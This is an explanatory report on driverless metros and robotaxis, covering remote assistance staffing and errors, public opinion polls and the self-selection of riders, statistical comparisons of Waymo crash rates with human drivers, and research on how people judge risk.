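A remote assistant can talk to a sleeping passenger but can't shake him by the shoulder, as a taxi driver would. When one Waymo passenger in Los Angeles slept through the end of a six-minute ride, a remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers and then called the emergency services. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the ride had ended. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about unresponsive passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. Dispatchers treat a silent passenger as a possible heart attack if the remote assistant can't tell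 whether the person is breathing, but only about three of the calls ended with a trip to hospital. The man in Los Angeles said the episode made him more likely to use Waymo, though he is only one rider and the help that impressed him came largely from the fire department.

Metro operators pay for their own roving teams, while robotaxi companies rely partly on public emergency crews. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, people had to move more than 60 stalled Waymos. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer got in and drove it into a garage, according to Motor1. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that, according to a local official, the delay didn't significantly affect patient care. It also notes that first responders train for stopped driverless cars.

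### What remote assistants can do

Most remote assistance is for the car rather than the passenger. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how theirs worked. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora's remote staff can offer information or advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate. The lorry's software follows their advice only if it finds a safe way to do so.

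Waymo's reply to the senator describes a similar arrangement. Nobody continuously watches the cars. When a car's software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to whichever qualified agent is free. The agent typically takes a few seconds to answer yes or no, or to suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps control throughout and can reject the suggestion, for example if a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path. The software resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. If the connection fails, the car should find somewhere to pull over by itself.

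The companies disagree about whether remote staff should ever move a car themselves. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla says its staff can, as a last resort, take over a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 mph. Zoox allows its staff only to give the car guidance.

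Tesla's approach could clear a blocked road without waiting for a police officer or company employee to arrive. But delayed video, or an attacker who gets into the system, could also do more damage. Aurora cites avoiding the risk of such an attack as an advantage of having no remote controls.

Delay matters less when staff only give advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. At 25 mph, a car covers 1.7 m in the shorter time and 2.8 m in the longer. It travels another 56 m if the agent takes five seconds to think, so it must be able to operate safely on its own until the advice arrives, wherever the agent sits.

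### Seventy people for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents were in the Philippines, and a US team handled collisions and contact with the police.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but its staffing limits how much attention each ride can get. Seventy agents on duty at all times work 11,760 hours a week in total, and Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents never paused, they could give each ride an average of only 106 seconds. So remote staff can't be secretly driving the cars for most of the journey, though the calculation doesn't show how many rides would have gone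 wrong without their help.

The number of cars per agent has probably changed since then. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October. If the same number of agents were on duty, each would cover about 60 cars. But Waymo may well have hired more agents, and it expected its cars to need help less often per mile.

Averages also don't show how long cars wait when many need help at once. Suppose a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights, 1,000 cars ask for help at the same time, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Even if all 70 agents were free, the last car would wait about seven minutes. Waymo can move work between its centres, but that doesn't help much if every agent is already busy.

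Remote assistance can also give a car the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the federal accident investigators' preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that stopped in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a school bus picking up children. The car prompted a remote agent to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

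Waymo's main safeguard is that its software can reject bad advice, such as a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected. But in Austin the software had requested advice because it was uncertain, and it is much less likely to overrule a person on the point it fails to resolve itself. The children there had no equivalent of a metro's protection system to guard them against a one-word error.

The NTSB places the agent involved in the school bus error in Novi, Michigan, so distance from the United States doesn't explain the mistake. Markey's office considered overseas agents a particular danger because they need only a local driving licence and have a slower connection, and it asked whether either problem had contributed to the error. The Novi agent may have been rushed, poorly trained or looking at a bad picture, but the cause isn't clear from the preliminary account.

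Remote staff can also make an accident less harmful. After a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a student in Santa Monica, an agent in the same Michigan centre called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

The United States had no federal standards for this work when Markey's office published its findings. Markey (2026) then wrote to the road safety regulator asking for federal oversight. Waymo points to a 2025 audit in which the certification company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's practices followed the industry's own guidance.

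California went further in April 2026, adopting rules that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* adds that companies must direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order, give first responders access to manual controls, and meet standards for remote staff. These rules mainly help first responders. There is still no published figure for how long riders wait for an answer after pressing the call button.

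### Is reassurance without function deceptive?

Nobody seems to have measured how many injuries a passenger alarm or a roving team prevents, so anyone judging these features has to start with what each one can do.

| Feature | What it can do | What a passenger is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Lift stop button and telephone | Stop the car and reach a person | Help is available |
| Recorded voice in a lift | Give instructions | The lift is working normally |
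| Metro alarm | Show a controller the car and open the way for help | Someone is paying attention |
| Robotaxi pulling over by itself | Get the car out of traffic | Not much, until it happens |
| Empty driver's cab | Nothing, unless staff can drive from it | A driver is there, or could be |

A feature that does little except reassure passengers isn't always deceptive. The voice in the lift began by telling riders that there was no operator, so anyone who found it calming would have had no reason to feel cheated when they learned how it worked.

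An empty cab, by contrast, reassures passengers most if they wrongly believe someone is inside. That belief could also do harm, because a passenger who smells smoke might lose vital time by running to the front and banging on the cab door instead of using the alarm. Passengers who then find the cab empty might reasonably wonder whether the alarm is fake too.

The best defence of the cab is that the people surveyed wanted one on a train they knew was driverless. If passengers know the cab is empty and still like it, nobody is deceiving them. An operator could put a sign on the door saying it is empty, or let staff drive the train from it in degraded mode. A cab with neither would be deceptive, and the evidence that it would win over nervous passengers is too weak to justify it.

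A real fallback can become deceptive too if the operator doesn't staff it properly. A call button that nobody answers for ten minutes is worse than an empty cab, because people will rely on it more. The French interviewees feared this when they worried about supervisors having too many trains.

Robotaxi companies have almost the reverse problem, since they have useful human help that most riders never see. Waymo published an explanation of its remote assistance in 2024, but it withholds the number of help requests its cars send and calls them "fully autonomous." That term may fairly describe who controls the steering, but it can mislead riders into thinking that no human judgment is involved, when one wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan sent a car past a school bus.

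## How riding changes opinion, and what polls can show

People in the robotaxi business often argue that the public dislikes driverless cars only until it tries them. *Self-Driving Taxis Gain Trust Among Users* (Hope, 2024) reported this as the main finding of a study by the market research company J.D. Power. If the argument is right, opposition should fade as services spread, and companies needn't worry much about polls of people who have never ridden. But the first people to try a driverless car are probably those who already liked the idea, so comparing riders with everyone else can easily exaggerate the effect of riding. Polls are also hard to compare because pollsters ask different questions.

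### What Europeans want from a driverless train

The wording problem shows up even within one questionnaire. In their 2025 survey, Borsci and colleagues gave people in 23 countries a description of each grade of automation and asked which they would choose:

| Grade | Who is aboard | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | A driver, who drives | 10% |
| GoA2 | A driver, who supervises | 36% |
| GoA3 | An attendant but no driver | 47% |
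| GoA4 | No staff needed | 7% |

So 54% chose a train without a driver, but most of them wanted an attendant. The team also asked whether people would rather ride a driverless train or one with a human driver. Only 12% preferred the driverless train and 35% the human driver, while 53% were happy with either. In total, 65% had no objection to a driverless train, although some of them may have imagined one with an attendant. In its recommendations, the team treats the 7% as the share who "accept" full automation, wrongly assuming that people who prefer to have staff on board would refuse to ride without them.

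The gap between 47% and 7% is the survey's clearest evidence that staff matter. The team also modelled which attitudes went with support for introducing driverless trains. Each extra point people gave, on a five-point scale, to the importance of having staff aboard multiplied the odds of stronger support by 0.60, which would lower a 50% chance of supporting the trains to about 38%. Each extra point for screens, apps and remote staff as a substitute multiplied the odds by 1.44, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%.

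Neither number predicts what would happen if an operator hired more attendants or improved its remote help. They mostly show that, as one would expect, people who want staff aboard are less keen on driverless trains. The result for remote communication is also uncertain. Its margin of error runs from 1.05, barely any effect, to 1.96, and the team warns that its automated way of choosing predictors makes the results look more certain than they are.

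The sample also has limits. An online panel supplied 381 of the 519 people and paid them €1.50 each. The other 138 were volunteers who responded to advertisements on social media, and they were less inclined to use driverless trains, so a different mix would have changed the results. Almost half the sample lived in southern Europe and only 8% in the north. The average age was 37, and 61% were men. The preference for an attendant is large enough that a more representative sample would probably show it too, though the exact percentages might differ.

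*Autonomous rail transport* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports a more favorable result than the European one. In a study of more than 1,500 people, over half wouldn't mind self-driving commuter trains in their area, and more than one in five would actively prefer them. Approval was somewhat lower for regional and long-distance trains. The two results don't contradict each other, because DLR asked about GoA3 and GoA4 together, which made its question easier to answer favorably. Many passengers worried about who would help them on the spot if something went wrong, which may be why they were warier of long journeys.

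Some earlier studies found that people who had used automated transport were more favourable to it. For *User Acceptance of Fully Autonomous Public Transport*, Pakusch and Bossauer surveyed 201 people in Germany in 2016, many of them students. Of those who had already used an automated vehicle, 88% could imagine regularly using driverless public transport, compared with 72% of the rest. In the 2025 European survey, about 37% of respondents had such experience, but having it didn't predict whether they supported driverless trains or intended to use them.

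That null result is weaker than it looks, because Borsci's team adjusted for fear of the trains when modelling people's intention to use them. If riding makes people more willing to use the trains by making them less afraid, that adjustment would hide the effect.

### Five robotaxi polls from 2026

Few Americans have ridden in a robotaxi. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). A larger national survey put the figure at 7% (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*).

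Local polls give similar numbers. In Los Angeles County, 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had used a robotaxi in the past year and 28% had used a service with a driver, such as Uber, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026). In Denver, 10% of 400 likely voters surveyed in August had ridden in a robotaxi, according to Axios' *Poll*. Waymo hadn't yet opened to the public there, so most of those riders had presumably used one in another city. The San Francisco Chronicle polled 1,077 registered voters in San Francisco, and the trade magazine Mass Transit republished the results.

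| Source | Question | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop, US | Comfortable riding in one? | 7% extremely or very, 16% somewhat |
| Batur and Pendyala, US | Comfortable riding alone in one? | 25% very or somewhat |
| Axios, Denver | Likely to ride in one? | 32%, plus the 10% who already had |
| USC Schaeffer Center, Los Angeles | Safe from accidents? | 9% |
| USC Schaeffer Center, Los Angeles | Safe from harassment or crime? | 23% |
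| Mass Transit, San Francisco | A good thing? | 42% |

Two good national surveys almost agree on how many Americans are comfortable with driverless cars, although a newspaper could cite one for a figure of 7% and the other for 25%. The 7% comes from Pew and leaves out people who said they were "somewhat comfortable." Including them brings Pew's total to 23%.

The Los Angeles researchers found that people's views of robotaxi safety differed greatly depending on the danger mentioned. Only 9% considered robotaxis safe from accidents, though the figure for services with a driver was little better at 12%. On harassment and crime, people rated robotaxis safer than anything except a private car. Men saw little difference between robotaxis and services with a driver in this respect, but 21% of women considered robotaxis safe, compared with 13% for services with a driver, which suggests that some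 passengers worry less without a driver.

The Chronicle's poll looks the most favourable partly because it let people say they had mixed feelings, and 39% did. Only 18% were negative. If the poll had made people with mixed feelings choose a side, it would have found more support and more opposition. Views also varied with politics, with 54% of moderates but only 25% of progressives calling the cars a good thing.

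Toronto residents made a similar distinction to the Europeans who wanted an attendant. Wilson (2026), in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, reports that they would let Waymo test its cars in the city, but only with a human driver behind the wheel, so both supporters and opponents of robotaxis could quote the poll accurately.

### The same question in different years

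Pollsters can avoid some of these problems by repeating a question. The motorists' association AAA has long asked Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) put the share who would be afraid at 78% in March 2017. *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (Automotive Fleet, 2019) put it at 63% in 2017, presumably from a second survey that year, and just over 70% in 2019. By 2025 the share was about 60%.

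Fear has fallen since early 2017, but it is barely below the lower of that year's two figures. The share who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% in the year to 2025, according to AAA's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*. About a quarter were neither afraid nor trusting, so the way a pollster handles undecided people could easily affect the results more than several years of real change in opinion.

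The AAA's research foundation has a better series, with about 2,000 drivers a year answering the same questions from 2019 to 2025. Zhang and colleagues, who found drivers growing more favorable toward automated trains but less so toward robotaxis, also followed 316 people for most of that period. When asked which level of automation they would be most comfortable having in their own car, 34% picked Level 4 or 5 at the start and 25% did at the end.

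Of the people who first chose Level 5, 57% later chose a lower level. Some of that drop could come from slightly careless answers, since people who start at the highest level can only move down. But carelessness should also move other people up to replace them. Going by the published percentages, 54 people left the group choosing Level 4 or 5 and only 27 joined it, which is unlikely to be chance. Probably few of the 316 had ridden in a robotaxi, so this is mainly evidence of how years of reading and hearing about driverless cars affected drivers' enthusiasm.

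In San Francisco, by contrast, voters' support for driverless passenger service rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is an advocacy group that welcomes the change, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers, but the Chronicle also found many more supporters than opponents.

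This is some of the best evidence that familiarity helps. San Franciscans saw robotaxis every day, while most Americans didn't. Both polls covered voters in general, so the result can't come from comparing keen riders with reluctant non-riders. But Cruise, the more troubled of the city's two main robotaxi companies, lost its driverless permits a month after the first poll, so familiarity wasn't the only thing that changed.

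YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 even as more of them considered using it. One explanation is that the two changes happened among different people, with Waymo winning customers in the cities it served and losing goodwill elsewhere.

### When enthusiasts ride first

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders. Pew found that 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders were extremely or very comfortable.

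People who have ridden in driverless cars can be more comfortable with them than people who haven't, even if riding changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 250 out of 1,000 adults are comfortable with driverless cars and 750 aren't. Fifty of the comfortable people take a ride, but only 20 of the others do, perhaps because a friend ordered the car. If nobody changes their mind, 50 of the 70 riders (71%) are comfortable, compared with 200 of the 930 non-riders (22%).

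| | Comfortable | Not comfortable | Share comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Non-riders | 200 | 730 | 22% |
| Everyone | 250 | 750 | 25% |

Batur and Pendyala report almost identical results: 7% have ridden, and 72% of riders, 21% of non-riders and 25% of everyone are comfortable. So their data are compatible with riding having no effect or a large one. If only 15 of the 70 riders had been comfortable beforehand, riding would have made 35 more people comfortable, half of those who tried it. Surveying each person only once can't distinguish between these possibilities.

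For self-selection to explain the whole gap, people already comfortable with the cars would have to be about 7.5 times as likely as others to take a ride. That ratio is high but not implausible. In the same survey, adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Younger and more educated people were also more comfortable. Adjusting for age and education would help, but people of the same age and education can still differ in how much they like new technology.

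Self-selection should be weaker among train riders, since hardly anyone takes an airport train out of enthusiasm for automation. Most of the experienced people in Pakusch and Bossauer's survey had used driverless trains or metros, including airport shuttles, and some had barely noticed the lack of a driver. The gap between experienced and inexperienced people was 16 percentage points, compared with 51 for American robotaxi riders. This is consistent with self-selection inflating the robotaxi figure. But the comparison is imperfect, because the survey questions differed and most of the inexperienced Germans were already willing, which left less room for a gap.

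### Asking the same people before and after

A before-and-after study deals with part of the problem by comparing the same people's views before and after a ride. In late 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues recruited 30 people in Guangzhou, China, who had never ridden in an autonomous vehicle (*An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, 2024). Each took a 40-minute trip through the city in a commercial Pony.ai robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. Their average trust rose by 0.74 points on a 1-to-7 scale, with a margin of error from 0.34 to 1.13.

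That is reasonable evidence that a first ride can raise trust. But all 30 riders were volunteers aged 18 to 36, and two experimenters sat in the car with them. Every ride went smoothly. No comparison group answered the questions twice without riding, and riders may give favorable answers to a researcher who has just taken them out in a robotaxi. The researchers also measured trust straight after the trip, when the effect was probably strongest. Willingness to use and pay for robotaxis rose clearly only among the men.

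A less impressive vehicle can have the opposite effect. In *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2023) questioned 161 people in Dunedin, Florida, before and after they rode a small self-driving shuttle with an attendant aboard and a top speed of 20 km/h. The shuttle sometimes braked sharply for overhanging branches or overtaking cars, and the more often it did so, the more likely passengers were to think worse of it afterwards. One sharp stop led to a rear-end collision in which nobody was hurt, but all four participants aboard became more negative.

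Riding shows people what the service is like, and they like it more if it turns out better than they feared, so a ride doesn't reliably make them more favourable. Today's robotaxis are presumably much smoother than a shuttle from 2022, so a first ride probably wins some people over. But the before-and-after evidence comes from small groups of willing participants and falls far short of showing that riding accounts for the 51-point gap.

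A better test would randomly offer a free trip to half of a large group of people who say they would never ride, then question everyone again a few months later. Many would turn the offer down, which would be useful to know, because riding can't change the minds of people who won't get into the car.

### The people outside the car

Even a perfect study of riders would leave out most of the people robotaxis affect. A rider chooses the trip, benefits from it and can take a different taxi next time, while a cyclist in the next lane gets no benefit and can avoid the risk only by staying off the road. The rider's comfort also isn't good evidence of the cyclist's safety, because a passenger looking at a phone may not notice the car passing someone too closely.

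In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 22% of Americans would be comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car, about the same as the 25% who would be comfortable riding alone in one. But people can avoid riding in a driverless car more easily than they can avoid being near one. Past riders were about three times as likely as others to be comfortable walking or cycling nearby, but self-selection affects that comparison in the same way.

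The gap is wider for lorries, which people can benefit from without riding in them. J.D. Power (2026) surveyed 2,898 US vehicle owners and found them more comfortable with self-driving lorries carrying goods than with anything else it measured. Yet only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with one. A poll could therefore make the public look ready or unready for driverless lorries, depending on whether the question was about deliveries or sharing the road.

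Pedestrians can also learn to trust the cars. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, paid 33 people in China to spend 20 minutes repeatedly crossing a road that robotaxis used. The road had no traffic lights, so they had to judge when a car would let them cross. Trust generally rose, and it rose most among people who felt safe crossing in front of the cars. But the researchers measured that feeling only afterwards, so it may have resulted from the experiment rather than caused the greater trust.

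The robotaxis in this experiment always behaved safely, and the pedestrians had agreed to take part. Someone who first encounters a robotaxi stopped across a crossing would form a different impression. People who admitted to careless habits, such as crossing without looking, tended to trust the cars more. The researchers suggest that such people benefit most from a car that always gives way. If so, greater trust could make pedestrians less careful, which would be a problem if the cars didn't always stop.

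In Dunedin, Long and colleagues asked each passenger to answer as a rider, a pedestrian and a driver sharing the road. Sharp braking made opinions worse from all three points of view. The researchers conclude that it mattered most when passengers answered as drivers, but the largest coefficient in their model is for riders, so that ranking is doubtful. Still, a driver following the shuttle would understandably dislike a vehicle that might stop suddenly for a branch.

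Bystanders also complain about more than collisions. Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport chief, told the Chronicle that robotaxis add to congestion and tend to park in bike lanes. A passenger may find it convenient to get out there, even though a cyclist has to swerve into traffic to get around the car. Asking more passengers how they enjoyed the ride would not reveal that problem.

Three quarters of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in a driverless car were about as likely to want this as people who hadn't, so riders don't seem to treat their own comfort as a reason to leave communities out of the decision.

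## How safe is safe enough, and how it is shown

To find out how likely a robotaxi is to hurt people, researchers have to count its crashes and compare them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. How comfortable people feel near a robotaxi doesn't show that risk. The comparison is difficult because deaths are rare even with human drivers.

### Why deaths take so long to count

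Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true death rate is r per mile and deaths happen independently, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−rn). The usual 95% upper limit on the death rate is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100 million miles without a death, a fleet's true death rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 million miles. The US rate was 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, an announcement from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The fleet could therefore be about three times as deadly as ordinary traffic. Human drivers would also cover 100 million miles without a death about 36% of the time (e^−1.02), so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of safety.

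The fleet would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death to bring the upper limit down to 1.02. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) put the distance at 275 million miles. The required distance has grown since then because the human death rate has fallen.

A company also can't keep extending a test after a failure until it passes, because each extension gives it another chance to pass by luck. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns against this, using the same formula, which it takes from ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of driving systems. A test planned from the start to allow for one death would need about 465 million miles.

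Researchers can judge a fleet's safety much sooner by counting injuries instead of deaths. RAND put the 2013 rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 for every death, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate. A real fleet will have some injuries, but researchers can still compare its rate with that of human drivers. The drawback is that a car could avoid most minor injuries and still perform badly in the rare situations that kill people.

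### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of driverless and human crashes, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It gets its own crash data from reports that NHTSA requires and the human data from police records in the same areas. It leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

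| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes, against the number expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 3 against 58 |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 183 against 1,024 |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 80 against 437 |

The counts in the last column follow from Waymo's percentages. If the human figures are exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 85% to 99% for serious injuries and from 79% to 85% for all injuries. Luck can't plausibly explain differences that large, though a mistake in the human figures could change them.

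Almost half of the improvement comes from intersections. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. That makes sense, because a car can avoid running a red light but has little control over the driver behind it.

The best independent check is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines: crash experiences of highly automated vehicles and human drivers*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, instead of estimating how many crashes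 human drivers fail to report.

Sixty-four of Waymo's driverless crashes met or might have met that test, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (interval: 68% to 89%).

The result depends heavily on which crashes count. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample would give about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. The researchers excluded 308 of them, and about 139 of those exclusions would have to be wrong for Waymo to be no better than human drivers, so a few doubtful judgements wouldn't change the conclusion.

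Neither analysis shows whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance, and would have none a third of the time. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Its cars have since been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 that NBC Bay Area described as the first involving a driverless car. In another, in Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

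### Objections to the comparison

The transport news site Streetsblog USA objects in *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) that human drivers set too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. But if careful drivers had half as many crashes as the average, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious ones than those careful drivers.

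*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than all cars. Compared with recent cars that have modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Using newer cars accounts for vehicle age, but the comparison still includes drunk drivers.

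The choice of human crash figures matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh's team found 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo focused on the dense streets where its cars work, while Teoh's team covered the whole urban area. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower in the comparison least favourable to it, which sets all of its injury crashes against the lower human rate. So Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average driver on these streets, but how much safer is much less certain.

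Both analyses leave out freeways, so they can't show how safely Waymo's cars drive on them. They also can't fully separate the effect of good driving from the effect of easy roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh's team counted happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and nobody has the mileage figures needed to correct for speed limits. Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood probably reduces this problem, because human drivers there use many of the same slow streets. Another limit is that none of Waymo's five areas gets much snow.

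Waymo wrote the larger study, supplied the mileage for both, and describes its own crashes to the regulator. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, shows why that could be a problem. Jang used an AI model, Claude, to classify automated-car crashes from the companies' descriptions. Coded data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached that conclusion from the descriptions in only 7 of them. Some descriptions also omitted an injury or airbag deployment that the company had recorded elsewhere in the same report.

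Jang therefore used the coded data to determine who hit whom. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them (interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The companies also supply the coded data, but a slanted description can't produce this result. Sudden braking could improve the cars' ratio by causing more drivers to hit them, although Jang found no sign of that.

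Inflated mileage is a less likely explanation, because Waymo would have had to report more than three times its true distance to produce the difference that Teoh's team found. A bigger limitation is that other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so the evidence that robotaxis are safer applies only to Waymo.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because there is nobody inside to hurt. About half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes Teoh's team counted were empty. In Jang's data, someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only driverless cars with people aboard raises the driverless figure to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Waymo has a good answer to this, which is that its cars' airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which an airbag fired fell by the same 82% as injury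 crashes.

The hardest objection to answer is that the software keeps changing. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warned that every update could make earlier experience irrelevant. Another message in the same discussion compares the problem to certifying an airliner. Most large airliners have good records, but the regulator has to work out whether a new type is one of the rare dangerous ones.

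Waymo says it evaluates each new version before release, and that safety researchers routinely combine data from different versions of a technology. Its mileage also helps it detect an update that causes more injuries. The fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, which at its usual crash rate means 2.6 injury crashes a week. If an update made the cars as bad as average human drivers, that number would rise to about 15, and the company should notice within days. But a statistical record on deaths would take 294 million miles, or about 75 weeks of driving, and the company would probably have changed the software many times by then.

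### Passenger safety on driverless metros

Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of driverless metros. Passenger deaths on them are rare, but in January 2022 a woman died after getting trapped at the platform doors on Shanghai's driverless Line 15.

Metros carry so many people that a good record soon becomes convincing. If a network carried a billion passengers a year and had no deaths from collisions in ten years, the upper limit on the death rate would be 3 per 10 billion journeys. It would be much harder to show that removing the driver made the trains safer, because metros with drivers also have few collisions, and driverless lines tend to be newer and have platform doors.

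The platform doors probably prevent more deaths than removing the driver does. Ueda, Sawada and Matsubayashi found in 2015 that half-height doors reduced suicides at stations in greater Tokyo by 76%, with an interval from 33% to 93%. A city could get most of that benefit by installing doors on lines that still have drivers.

Metro operators have also needed statistics less, because they can make most of their safety case before a line opens. A robotaxi company has to rely more on its driving record, and other road users bear some of the risk while it builds that record.

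### Why people ask more of machines

Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state highway safety offices. Responding to Teoh's study in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

People seem to hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers. In 2019 Liu, Yang and Xu published a survey of 499 people in China, some of whom judged whether various levels of risk from self-driving cars were acceptable, while others did the same for human drivers. For the same share of people to tolerate them, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. Waymo's figures suggest that human drivers have injury crashes about 5.6 times as often as its cars do, so its cars would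 meet that standard if they reduced deaths by the same factor. But half the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about a hundred times lower than it is now.

One possible reason is that people haven't chosen the risk. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated benefits of various activities. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as using electric power. But Otway and Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions.

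In a 1978 study, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. For a given benefit, people tolerated more risk if it was voluntary, familiar and under their control. Slovic later grouped such qualities into two dimensions, how much people dread a hazard and how unknown it seems. In 2016, Fox-Glassman and Weber reported broadly the same two dimensions after repeating the 1978 study with an online sample.

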